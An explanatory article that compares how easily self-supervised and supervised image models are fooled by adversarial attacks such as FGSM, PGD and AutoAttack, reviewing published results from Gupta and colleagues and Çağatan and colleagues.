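# Are large pretrained vision and language models easier to fool than supervised models trained on curated labels?

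## What is being compared, and how is vulnerability measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a machine-learning model errs, although a person would still give the original answer. The usual illustration is a photograph with a faint pattern added. People see the same photograph, but an image classifier (a model that sorts images into classes) assigns it to an unrelated class. Much of the early research dealt with supervised models, which learn from labels that people assigned or checked.

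Large models now mostly learn without curated labels. They train on images alone, on images paired with their captions from the web, or on raw text, and are adapted to a particular task afterwards. Published studies disagree about whether this makes them easier to fool. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, concluded that contrastive training does. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested several of the same training methods and found them generally more robust than supervised training. The two studies used different sets of attacks and summarised the results differently, so interpreting either finding requires knowing what an attack does and what the reported percentage counts.

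### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let f be a classifier, x an input and y its correct class. Let L be the loss, a number that rises as the output of f moves away from y. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

max L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Researchers call δ the perturbation and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The attack succeeds if the top-scoring class for x + δ is no longer y. The loss is only a stand-in for that goal, because a perturbation can raise it without changing the predicted class.

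The bars ‖·‖ denote a norm, a way of measuring size. Most experiments on images use the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Others use ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A budget of 0.5 in ℓ2 and a budget of 1/255 in ℓ∞ permit different sets of images, so accuracies measured under them are not comparable.

An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. With ε = 1/255, the attacker may change each value by one step, the smallest change such an image can store, so 128 may become 127 or 129. With ε = 8/255, 128 may become anything from 120 to 136, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. The attacker may change every value at once.

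*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small images, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. These limits came from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) object in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that 8/255 is unrealistically strong. One of their detectors, which looks for traces of manipulation in the frequency spectrum of a network's internal features, missed 0.33% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by the leaderboard's own attack, but 47% of those altered by DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that will fool the network.

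*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why moving each input value by just one step out of 255 can matter for a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by εmn, which grows with n even though no single value moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 1/255 the output shifts by about 590m, as much as if the attacker had switched 590 values of average weight from one end of the range to the other.

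Goodfellow and his co-authors suggested that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this. An image and its adversarial counterpart lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above therefore explains why linear models are vulnerable, but at best it only partly explains why deep networks are.

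### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is the simplest attack in common use. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally shows how to adjust a model's weights, then yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: one number per colour value, whose sign indicates whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. The attacker discards the magnitudes, keeps the signs and moves every value by the full budget:

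x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

FGSM takes about as much computation as one training step. At a very large perturbation budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. Yet *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed for speed rather than to find the best perturbation. The gradient describes the loss only at x, and the slope may be quite different after one large step.

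Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the jump with many small steps. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y)) )

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, so the search can follow a curved loss. The attacker can also restart from other random points and keep the best result.

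A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used. Mądry's group trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and attacked it at 8/255. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Croce and colleagues explain that computing the exact share of images on which no permitted perturbation works is in general intractable, and that any actual attack gives only an upper bound on it. This can distort a comparison between two training methods, because an attack that happens to work badly on one kind of model will make that kind look robust.

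Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to address this problem. Their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traces many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein showed the reverse on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. When they divided the model's outputs by a constant, PGD found many more adversarial examples.

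Their remedy combines four attacks with fixed settings. The first is PGD with an automatic step size, which halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. The second runs the same search with a different loss, a ratio of differences between output scores that stays the same when the scores are rescaled, and targets the nine most promising wrong classes one at a time. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image, guided by the model's output scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

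Croce and Hein applied the set to 49 deterministic models from published papers on defences. They measured lower accuracy than the original paper had claimed for all but one model, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under the first of the four attacks and 0.00% under the second, so testing with only the first would have made it look almost invulnerable.

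### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Comparisons most often differ in the attacker's knowledge. White-box attacks, such as FGSM, PGD and three of the attacks in AutoAttack, use the model's weights and gradients. Black-box attacks do not, although the attacker may still submit inputs and read the outputs, as in Square Attack.

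A transfer attack is a black-box attack in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and sends them to the target. Mądry and colleagues tried this on the CIFAR-10 network described above. Seven-step PGD examples from an independently trained copy reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for the direct attack. Examples from a copy trained only on ordinary images reduced it to 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy. Transfer results therefore depend on the substitute as well as the target. If the substitute is a supervised model, a supervised target may do worse because the two are similar, which would make every other kind of model in the comparison look more robust.

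The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to all images, chosen to raise the average loss over a whole dataset. It is harder to find, but once it exists the attacker can use it on any image without further computation. Çağatan and colleagues ran both kinds of attack and averaged the results into their headline score, so it can't be compared with accuracy under PGD at one budget.

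Some studies set no perturbation budget. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with black-box changes that anyone can see, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture. Without a budget, researchers must check separately that people still give the original answer. In this study, six participants stayed above 93% accuracy on the pattern-covered images at every opacity. But the study also counts blur, noise and artistic renditions of objects as attacks. These were not chosen to make a particular model err, which is why Croce and colleagues keep common corruptions such as blur on a separate leaderboard. Such results concern robustness in a wider sense, and a model can improve on them while remaining defenceless against PGD.

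A word can't be changed by a small fraction the way a pixel value can, so text has no counterpart to an image budget of 1/255. Attacks on text classifiers instead replace, insert or delete characters or words. The budget is a maximum number of edits or a minimum similarity in meaning to the original text, and whether a reader would still give the original answer is a matter of judgement.

### How the models learn

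Supervised training gives the model an input and its label. An ImageNet classifier outputs 1,000 scores, and training raises the score of the correct class relative to the others. Training adjusts the final layer and all the layers beneath it together for this one purpose.

Contrastive learning creates a training task from the images themselves. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph, such as by cropping it and shifting its colours. Training pulls the two copies together in the model's internal space and pushes all other images in the batch away, using a loss based on a ratio of similarities. Because training uses no labels, it also pushes apart two different photographs of dogs, as Gupta and colleagues stress.

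In self-distillation, the approach of BYOL and DINO, two versions of the same network process two alterations of an image. One version learns to predict the output of the other, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first version's weights. Because nothing pushes the outputs for different images apart, the two versions could agree trivially by giving the same output for every image. According to Çağatan and colleagues, these methods avoid this collapse by making the two versions asymmetric.

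Masked reconstruction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. The masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the missing pixels directly. This task does not require the network to classify image pairs as matching or not, and its features usually need more adaptation before they can be used for classification.

Image-caption models such as CLIP have one encoder for images and one for text. Training moves each image's encoding closer to that of the text that accompanied it on the web and away from those of the other texts in the batch. This is contrastive learning with a caption in place of the second altered copy of the image. People wrote the captions, but not to sort images into a fixed list of classes, so the caption on a photo of a dog may mention the photographer's holiday and not the dog.

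Language models learn by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the preceding text. An older family of models learns by predicting words hidden in a sentence. In both cases the text supplies the correct answer, so no one has to annotate it. The model is applied to a classification task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, after this training.

### Labels are not the same as curation

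Discussions of "curated labels" conflate two properties of a dataset. Labels record what each example shows, while curation is the selection of which examples to include. Datasets often have both, but they can have one without the other.

| Training data | Labels | Curation | Typical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | Yes, 1,000 classes | Yes, by people | Supervised ResNet and ViT |
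| ImageNet images without labels | No | Yes, the same images | SimCLR, BYOL, DINO |
| DINOv2's automatically filtered images | No | Yes, by software | DINOv2 |
| Web images with captions | No, only the accompanying text | Little, and it varies | CLIP, SigLIP |
| Raw web text | No | Little, mostly automatic filters | Language models |

To isolate the effect of labelling, a study has to compare models trained on the same images with and without labels. Çağatan and colleagues came close. Their main models all had encoders with 23.5 million parameters and trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and only the supervised baseline used the labels. But the label-free models still benefited from human choices, because people had picked the photographs to represent particular classes. Comparing a supervised ImageNet model with CLIP is less controlled, because the two differ in labels, curation, amount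 of data and often architecture.

Curation may well matter more than the volume of training data. In the tests of Zimmerli and colleagues, the largest DINOv2 model was slightly harder to fool than SigLIP, an image-caption model trained on roughly 155 times as much data. They suspect that many CLIP models did worse than their volume of data would predict because web data is of poorer quality. They infer this from comparing finished models, which also differed in many other ways.

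### Turning an encoder into a classifier

Training without labels produces an encoder, which turns an input into a vector of features. The encoder has no output for "dog" or "truck", so someone has to add a classifier before an attacker can cause an error in the sense defined above.

The lightest addition is a linear probe, a single layer trained on labelled examples on top of a frozen encoder. Zimmerli's group trained probes for the first version of DINO and for MAE on the ImageNet training set. A "label-free" model in such a comparison has therefore been trained with labels, though only in its last layer. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder's weights on the labelled task, so the features under attack no longer come purely from the original training. Çağatan's group preferred linear probes for this reason, and found that the difference between self-supervised and supervised models narrowed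 considerably after fine-tuning.

Zero-shot classification requires no labelled examples of the task. For CLIP, the researcher writes a description such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and the text encoder turns each description into a vector. CLIP then predicts the class whose vector is closest to the image's vector. The text vectors serve as the final layer of the classifier, so a different wording would move the boundaries between classes.

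In each case the attack passes through the added part. If e is the encoder and h the classifier on top, the complete model is f(x) = h(e(x)), and with z = e(x) the chain rule gives

∇ₓ L = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(h(z), y)

where J(x) is the matrix that describes how each feature responds to each input value. The encoder determines J(x). The added classifier determines which movements in feature space would cause an error, and the attacker needs both. Two probes on one frozen encoder can thus yield different robust accuracies. They can also differ merely in appearance: a probe with very large output scores could shrink the gradients and blunt PGD, in the way that Croce and Hein described, without making the encoder any less sensitive. AutoAttack offers some protection against this, and a single run of PGD offers none.

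### Four measures that can disagree

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The relative drop expresses the loss as a fraction of the starting point:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

Suppose an attack reduces one model's accuracy from 95% to 20% and another's from 75% to 18%. The first model has the higher robust accuracy, but its relative drop is also larger, at 79% (75 of 95 points) compared with 76% (57 of 75). Which model is easier to fool depends on whether we measure the number of correct answers that remain or the chance that a given correct answer survives.

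In published results too, the model with higher accuracy under attack can have the larger relative drop. Gupta and colleagues used PGD at a budget of 0.25/255 to attack two versions of the Vision Transformer (ViT), an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The supervised version's accuracy fell from 81.07% to 59.57%, a relative drop of 27%, and the DINO version's fell from 77.99% to 57.95%, a relative drop of 26%. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, DINO had both the higher accuracy (51.46% against 46.99%) and the smaller relative drop. In the averages that Çağatan and colleagues report for ImageNet, SimCLR had lower accuracy under attack than the supervised model (32.1% against 34.5%) but a smaller relative drop (53% against 55%).

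Attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns into errors. It equals the relative drop in accuracy if inputs that were wrong from the start are also counted as wrong under attack, as is the practice with AutoAttack. With masks or blur the two measures can differ, because these changes are not chosen to fool the model and sometimes correct a mistake. Such corrections raise accuracy under attack, so the relative drop understates the success rate. Zimmerli and colleagues found that it did so by 3.09 percentage points on average over 684 combinations of model and attack. The denominator can also differ between papers. Lorenz and colleagues use the same name for a rate calculated over all test images, including those that the model had already misclassified.

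The relative drop adjusts only roughly for differences in clean accuracy. It treats two models as equal if they keep the same proportion of their clean accuracy under attack, but ordinary models may not follow that pattern. Effective robustness uses data instead of this assumption. Researchers plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy for many ordinary supervised models, fit a curve, and measure how far a new model lies above or below the curve at its own clean accuracy. Suppose supervised models with 75% clean accuracy typically had 14% robust accuracy, and those with 95% had 22%. In the example above, the model with 18% robust accuracy would then be four points better than expected, and the one with 20% would be two points worse. The method needs enough supervised models across the range of clean accuracy, all attacked in the same way.

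None of these measures can distinguish between models once every model is at zero. At the leaderboard's budget of 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the undefended networks of Lorenz's group on 100% of test images. Even 1/255 can be too large. Gupta's group attacked four versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with PGD at that budget, and accuracy fell to 0.65% for the supervised version, 0.24% for SimCLR, 0.20% for SwAV and 1.89% for BYOL. At a quarter of that budget, the same networks kept 28.22%, 10.89%, 11.73% and 32.61%, so the differences were clear. Changes that small are less realistic, though, because saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round them away. Such experiments measure how sensitive the network is as a mathematical function. An attacker who has to upload a normal picture would need a budget of at least 1/255, where these networks, without adversarial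 training, already misclassify almost every image.

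## Are self-supervised image models easier to fool than supervised ones trained on the same images?

Whether self-supervised image models are easier to fool depends on the training method. In published tests, some lost more accuracy under attack than supervised models trained on the same photographs, and others lost less.

Gupta and colleagues trained the same network with and without labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most of the other evidence comes from existing ImageNet models that different teams trained in different ways. Tests of these models cover more training methods, but they can't show whether a difference comes from the labels or from something else in the training.

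### One network trained in three ways

Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with three different losses. Cross-entropy is the standard supervised loss. Supervised contrastive learning uses labels to pull images of the same class together and push other classes away. SimCLR uses no labels, so it pulls each image only towards an altered copy of itself and pushes all other images away. Each network trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), which was enough for all three losses to converge. The random alterations of the images were the same, except that the colour changes were milder under cross-entropy. The accuracies below are averages over five training runs. The ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes to an image.

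| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, ℓ2 0.25 | PGD, ℓ1 8 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 15.7% | 16.5% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 92.7% | 26.8% | 8.3% | 11.5% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 74.9% | 14.3% | 11.5% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | 76.3% | 12.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
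| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 68.9% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 8.7% |

SimCLR had the lowest accuracy under every attack on both datasets. It also lost the largest share of its clean accuracy each time, so its lower clean accuracy does not account for the result. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it lost 85% of its clean accuracy, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 75% for supervised contrastive learning.

The supervised contrastive network is the most informative comparison because it uses the same type of loss as SimCLR and differs mainly in having labels. Labels helped on both datasets. Under AutoAttack, the supervised contrastive network kept almost 11 percentage points more accuracy than SimCLR on CIFAR-10, but only about 3 points more on CIFAR-100, where it did slightly worse than the cross-entropy network.

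The size of the gap also depends on the details of the attack. Gupta and colleagues report two sets of results for what appear to be the same two CIFAR-10 networks, both under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. In one, the supervised contrastive network keeps 18.4% accuracy and SimCLR keeps 8.3%. In the other, the figures are 24.8% and 17.1%. The supervised network is ahead in both, by 10.1 points in the first and 7.7 in the second.

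This is the best-controlled comparison of the two kinds of training, and it covers one architecture, small images and a single self-supervised method.

### Published ImageNet and video models

Gupta and colleagues next attacked models that other teams had trained on ImageNet, including SimCLR, BYOL, DINO, SwAV and MoCoV3. SwAV sorts images into clusters of equal size and trains the network to put both altered copies of an image into the same cluster. MoCoV3 is a contrastive method like SimCLR, but with a slowly updated second encoder like BYOL's. They ran PGD for 40 steps.

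| Model | Clean | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 28.2% | 0.7% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 69.0% | 10.9% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| SwAV ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% |
| BYOL ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 32.6% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Supervised ViT-B | 81.1% | 59.6% | 27.5% | 42.2% | 47.0% |
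| MoCoV3 ViT-B | 76.7% | 39.9% | 2.4% | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| DINO ViT-B | 78.0% | 58.0% | 14.1% | 36.6% | 51.5% |

SimCLR, SwAV and MoCoV3 did clearly worse than the supervised model of the same architecture. BYOL did slightly better than the supervised model under every attack, despite its lower clean accuracy. But its lead under AutoAttack was only about one point, and one trained copy of each model isn't enough to tell whether such a small lead would persist after retraining. The paper's conclusion is therefore about contrastive learning and methods that spread images out in a similar way, not self-supervision in general.

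DINO beat the supervised ViT under AutoAttack at 0.25/255 but kept only about half as much accuracy under PGD at 1/255 (14.1% against 27.5%). The order may have changed because the budget was larger or because PGD is a weaker attack. At 0.25/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 12.6 points lower than under PGD for the supervised ViT but only 6.5 points lower for DINO, so PGD overstated the supervised model's robustness by more. Gupta and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for these models at 1/255. If the same pattern holds there, the supervised model's real lead is smaller than the 13.4 points measured under PGD and might not exist.

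Ordinary image damage produced a similar ranking among the ResNets. At the mildest level of blur, noise, fog and other corruptions, SimCLR's drop in accuracy was on average 33% larger than the supervised model's, and SwAV's was 12% larger. BYOL did about as well as the supervised model.

The gap was wider in video. Gupta and colleagues compared supervised training with two contrastive methods, TCLR and CVRL, using an 18-layer network that recognises actions in short clips. On the UCF101 dataset, AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced TCLR's accuracy from 75.5% to 4.0% and the supervised model's from 59.4% to 12.6%. CVRL, whose clean accuracy of 60.2% was close to the supervised model's, fell to 3.7%. On the HMDB51 dataset, TCLR fell from 47.6% to 2.0% and the supervised model from 24.8% to 6.2%. The contrastive models did worse on both robust accuracy and relative drop.

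### Eight ResNets under 34 attacks

Çağatan and colleagues wrote that their findings contradict these results. They compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with the supervised ResNet-50 that comes with the PyTorch software library. Two of the seven, Barlow Twins and VICReg, make the features of two altered copies of an image agree while discouraging different features from carrying the same information. They use neither the contrastive loss nor self-distillation.

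The detailed figures come from *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, who ran 18 per-image attacks (counting different settings of FGSM and PGD separately) and 16 universal ones. The table gives the average accuracy under each group of attacks, with the relative drop in brackets.

| ResNet-50 | Clean | Per-image attacks | Universal attacks | All 34 attacks |
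|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1% | 31.4% (59%) | 38.0% (50%) | 34.5% (55%) |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 34.0% (54%) | 47.8% (36%) | 40.5% (46%) |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 32.9% (56%) | 45.8% (39%) | 38.9% (48%) |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 33.1% (54%) | 41.3% (42%) | 37.0% (48%) |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 33.1% (54%) | 40.2% (43%) | 36.5% (49%) |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% (61%) | 38.3% (44%) | 32.1% (53%) |
| DINO | 75.3% | 27.3% (64%) | 41.9% (44%) | 34.2% (55%) |
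| SwAV | 75.3% | 27.9% (63%) | 37.8% (50%) | 32.6% (57%) |

Across all attacks, five of the seven self-supervised models had a smaller relative drop than the supervised one, DINO tied with it, and SwAV did worse. Çağatan and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that self-supervised models were *consistently* more robust on ImageNet.

Under per-image attacks alone, four self-supervised models did better than the supervised model and three did worse, in both robust accuracy and relative drop. Most of the overall advantage of self-supervised training in this study comes from the universal attacks, under which no self-supervised model had a larger relative drop than the supervised one.

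SSP is a universal attack that tries to distort a network's internal features as much as possible. It left the supervised model with 9.4% accuracy and the others with 23% to 49%. Without SSP, the supervised model's average drop in accuracy under universal perturbations would shrink only from 50% to about 48%, which is still larger than that of every self-supervised model except SwAV.

The Barlow Twins and VICReg results may not be independent. With a linear probe trained on Pets, both models had 89.13% clean accuracy, 63.58% under FGSM at 0.25/255 and 25.08% under FGSM at 1/255. On Flowers, which like Pets is one of the study's smaller datasets, the two models also matched each other to the second decimal on all three measures. Encoders trained with different losses are unlikely to match so exactly, so the researchers may have tested one set of weights twice. This is only a suspicion, because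 some of the two models' object-detection results differ considerably, but it would still be prudent to count them as one piece of evidence.

The overall average gives all 34 attacks equal weight, although many of them barely separate the models. Six of the 18 per-image attacks left the supervised model with less than 2% accuracy, and five left it with more than 60%. The weakest changes a single pixel. The average therefore describes how a model does against this collection of attacks but, unlike a result under AutoAttack, does not estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. Of AutoAttack's four parts, Çağatan and colleagues ran only Square Attack. It left the supervised model with 0.9% accuracy, the lowest of the eight models, and SimCLR with 4.2%, contrary to the pattern Gupta's group found with all four parts.

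### How much the training recipe matters

All eight ResNets were trained on the same photographs, but for different numbers of epochs and with different image alterations. Self-supervised methods usually train for longer, so Çağatan and colleagues checked whether this affects robustness by testing versions of two models from earlier in training. MoCoV3's average drop was 48% after 100 epochs and 46% after 1,000. SwAV's was 60% after 100 and 57% after 800. Longer training helped slightly, but not enough to explain MoCoV3's lead over the supervised model.

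How the training images are altered may matter more. BYOL trained without colour distortions had an average drop of 55%, the same as the supervised model, whereas standard BYOL had a drop of 48%. The version without colour distortions also had much lower clean accuracy (63.8% against 74.6%), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour. Still, some of BYOL's advantage might come from image alterations that could also be used in supervised training. Gupta's CIFAR experiment largely controlled for this, and the self-supervised network did worse.

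Versions of a single method can also differ by more than self-supervised and supervised models do. The first version of MoCo lost 71% of its accuracy on average, the second 52% and the third 46%, which is a wider range than across the eight models in the main comparison. All three versions are contrastive ResNet-50s trained without labels.

### Where the two studies agree

The two groups tested several of the same published models and obtained almost identical accuracies with FGSM. Because the results agree, the budgets listed as "0.25" and "1" in the later study must mean 0.25/255 and 1/255. The budget is 0.25/255 throughout the following table, and both studies ran PGD for 40 steps.

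| Model | FGSM, Gupta and colleagues | FGSM, Çağatan and colleagues | PGD, Gupta and colleagues | PGD, Çağatan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 38.8% | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 24.3% | 24.3% | 10.9% | 26.8% |
| SwAV ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 26.7% |
| BYOL ResNet-50 | 39.4% | 39.4% | 32.6% | 39.8% |
| MoCoV3 ViT-B | 46.7% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 45.1% |
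| DINO ViT-B | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 57.9% |

Under these attacks, both studies place BYOL slightly above the supervised ResNet, and SimCLR and SwAV well below it, so their measurements on the four ResNets they share do not conflict. Their conclusions differ because Çağatan and colleagues added universal perturbations and tested more ResNets, some of which were more robust than the supervised one. How SimCLR compares with the supervised model depends on the type of attack. Its relative drop was larger than the supervised model's under per-image attacks (61% against 59%) but smaller under universal attacks (44% against 50%). Because the second difference outweighs the first, SimCLR appears harder to fool in the overall average.

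The PGD columns differ by more than the FGSM columns, and the later study's PGD attack seems to have been weak. It left SimCLR with 26.8%, compared with 24.3% after a single FGSM step of the same budget. A well-tuned iterative attack should do at least as much damage as one step. A step size larger than the budget could explain the result, because the search would keep jumping between the limits of the permitted range and rarely stop inside it. This is only a guess, since the supplement lists the number of steps but not their size. The weaker attack made the models look more alike, with the supervised ResNet 17 points ahead of SimCLR in the earlier study and 9 points ahead in the later one.

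MoCoV3 did badly as a ViT in Gupta and colleagues' study and best as a ResNet in Çağatan and colleagues' later one, so the difference in architecture may explain what looks like the studies' sharpest disagreement. The later study also tested MoCoV3 as a ViT and found it weaker. Its average drop was 46% as a ResNet, 61% as a ViT of similar size and 51% as a ViT with about four times as many parameters. DINO did better as a ViT, with drops of 55%, 46% and 42% respectively. A ranking of training methods obtained with one architecture may therefore not hold for another.

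These ViT averages need some care because Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt several universal attacks designed for convolutional networks, and some of the adapted versions hardly worked. One family of three lowered the larger DINO ViT's accuracy by only about half a point. Another attack, ASV, reduced every ViT to exactly 0.10%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes, but barely lowered the ResNets' accuracy. The study also has no supervised ViT, so while it can show that MoCoV3 loses robustness when the architecture changes, only Gupta's comparison shows a MoCoV3 ViT doing worse than a supervised one.

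Two further studies also found mixed results. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers Trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference between DINO and supervised training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the ARES benchmark for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* and found that masked autoencoders were less robust than models with normal supervised training, while MoCoV3 was more robust. Çağatan and colleagues also tested a masked autoencoder, which lost roughly half of its accuracy on average. They caution against comparing that figure with those of the linearly probed models, because the masked autoencoder had been partially fine-tuned.

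### When the encoder moves to another task

People often train an encoder on ImageNet and then use it for other tasks. Çağatan and colleagues tried this with nine smaller image-classification datasets, including aircraft, cars, flowers and food. With linear probes, the average drop was 60% for both the supervised encoder and SwAV, and between 51% and 57% for the other six. The models ranked in largely the same order as on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of drops (1 means the orders are identical).

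Results on individual datasets differed from that average. On CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.25/255 left the supervised encoder's probe with 36.5%, more than any of the seven self-supervised encoders (20.7% to 34.4%). On Flowers, the same attack left the supervised encoder with 37.3%, less than any of the self-supervised ones (46.7% to 66.4%). A study that used only one of these datasets could therefore have found either type of encoder easier to fool, depending on which dataset it used.

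Fine-tuning removed most of the difference. Averaged over the nine datasets, the drop was 46% for the supervised model and ranged from 42% (MoCoV3) to 48% (SimCLR) for the self-supervised models. A model's drop on ImageNet still predicted its drop on the new task under universal attacks (rank correlation 0.88), but no longer did under per-image attacks (0.12). Çağatan and colleagues infer that fine-tuning can repair the weaknesses that per-image attacks exploit but leaves much of the vulnerability to universal perturbations.

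In one case, under FGSM at 0.25/255 on CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder had the highest accuracy of the eight with a linear probe (42.8%) but the lowest after fine-tuning (62.3%, against 66.9% to 79.9% for the others). The more detailed fine-tuning results are of little use because the supplement repeats one set of per-image figures for five datasets, evidently by mistake. The averages do not match the repeated figures, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from the correct data.

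In segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, attacks reduced the score by 78% for the frozen supervised encoder and by 73% to 76% for the self-supervised ones. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the supervised encoder's score fell the least of the eight, by 74%, while the others fell by 75% to 84%. Because every model did so badly, Çağatan and colleagues suspect that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation layers on top of the encoder.

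Results were more mixed in object detection, where a model finds objects and draws boxes around them. The score is mean average precision, which combines how many objects the model finds with how many of its detections are right.

| Detection task | Supervised drop | Self-supervised drops |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA Person, frozen encoder | 79% | 75% to 85% |
| INRIA Person, encoder trained further | 89% | 72% to 83% |
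| COCO, frozen encoder | 67% | 50% to 60% |

The supervised encoder ranked in the middle in the first test and last in the other two. On COCO, a dataset with many kinds of object, its precision fell from 37.0% to 12.3%, while that of Barlow Twins fell from 37.9% to 18.8%. These attacks relied on transfer, so they measure something different from the white-box attacks used for most of the classification results. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that supervised encoders are safer in general.

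### How large the difference is

The differences between undefended models matter only when the attacker's budget is very small. In Gupta's matched experiment on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 1/255 left the cross-entropy network about five percentage points more accurate than SimCLR, but both had lost at least four-fifths of their accuracy. On ImageNet, PGD at 1/255 left none of the eight ResNets in the later study with more than 1.5% accuracy, and Gupta's ResNets did about as badly.

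A weak attack can make the difference appear to persist at larger budgets. With FGSM at 8/255, the supervised contrastive network on CIFAR-10 kept 38.8% accuracy and SimCLR kept 26.8%. When Gupta and colleagues used the stronger attacks PGD and AutoAttack at the same budget, the undefended supervised and self-supervised networks both scored 0.0%.

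## Why would training without labels change how easily a model is fooled?

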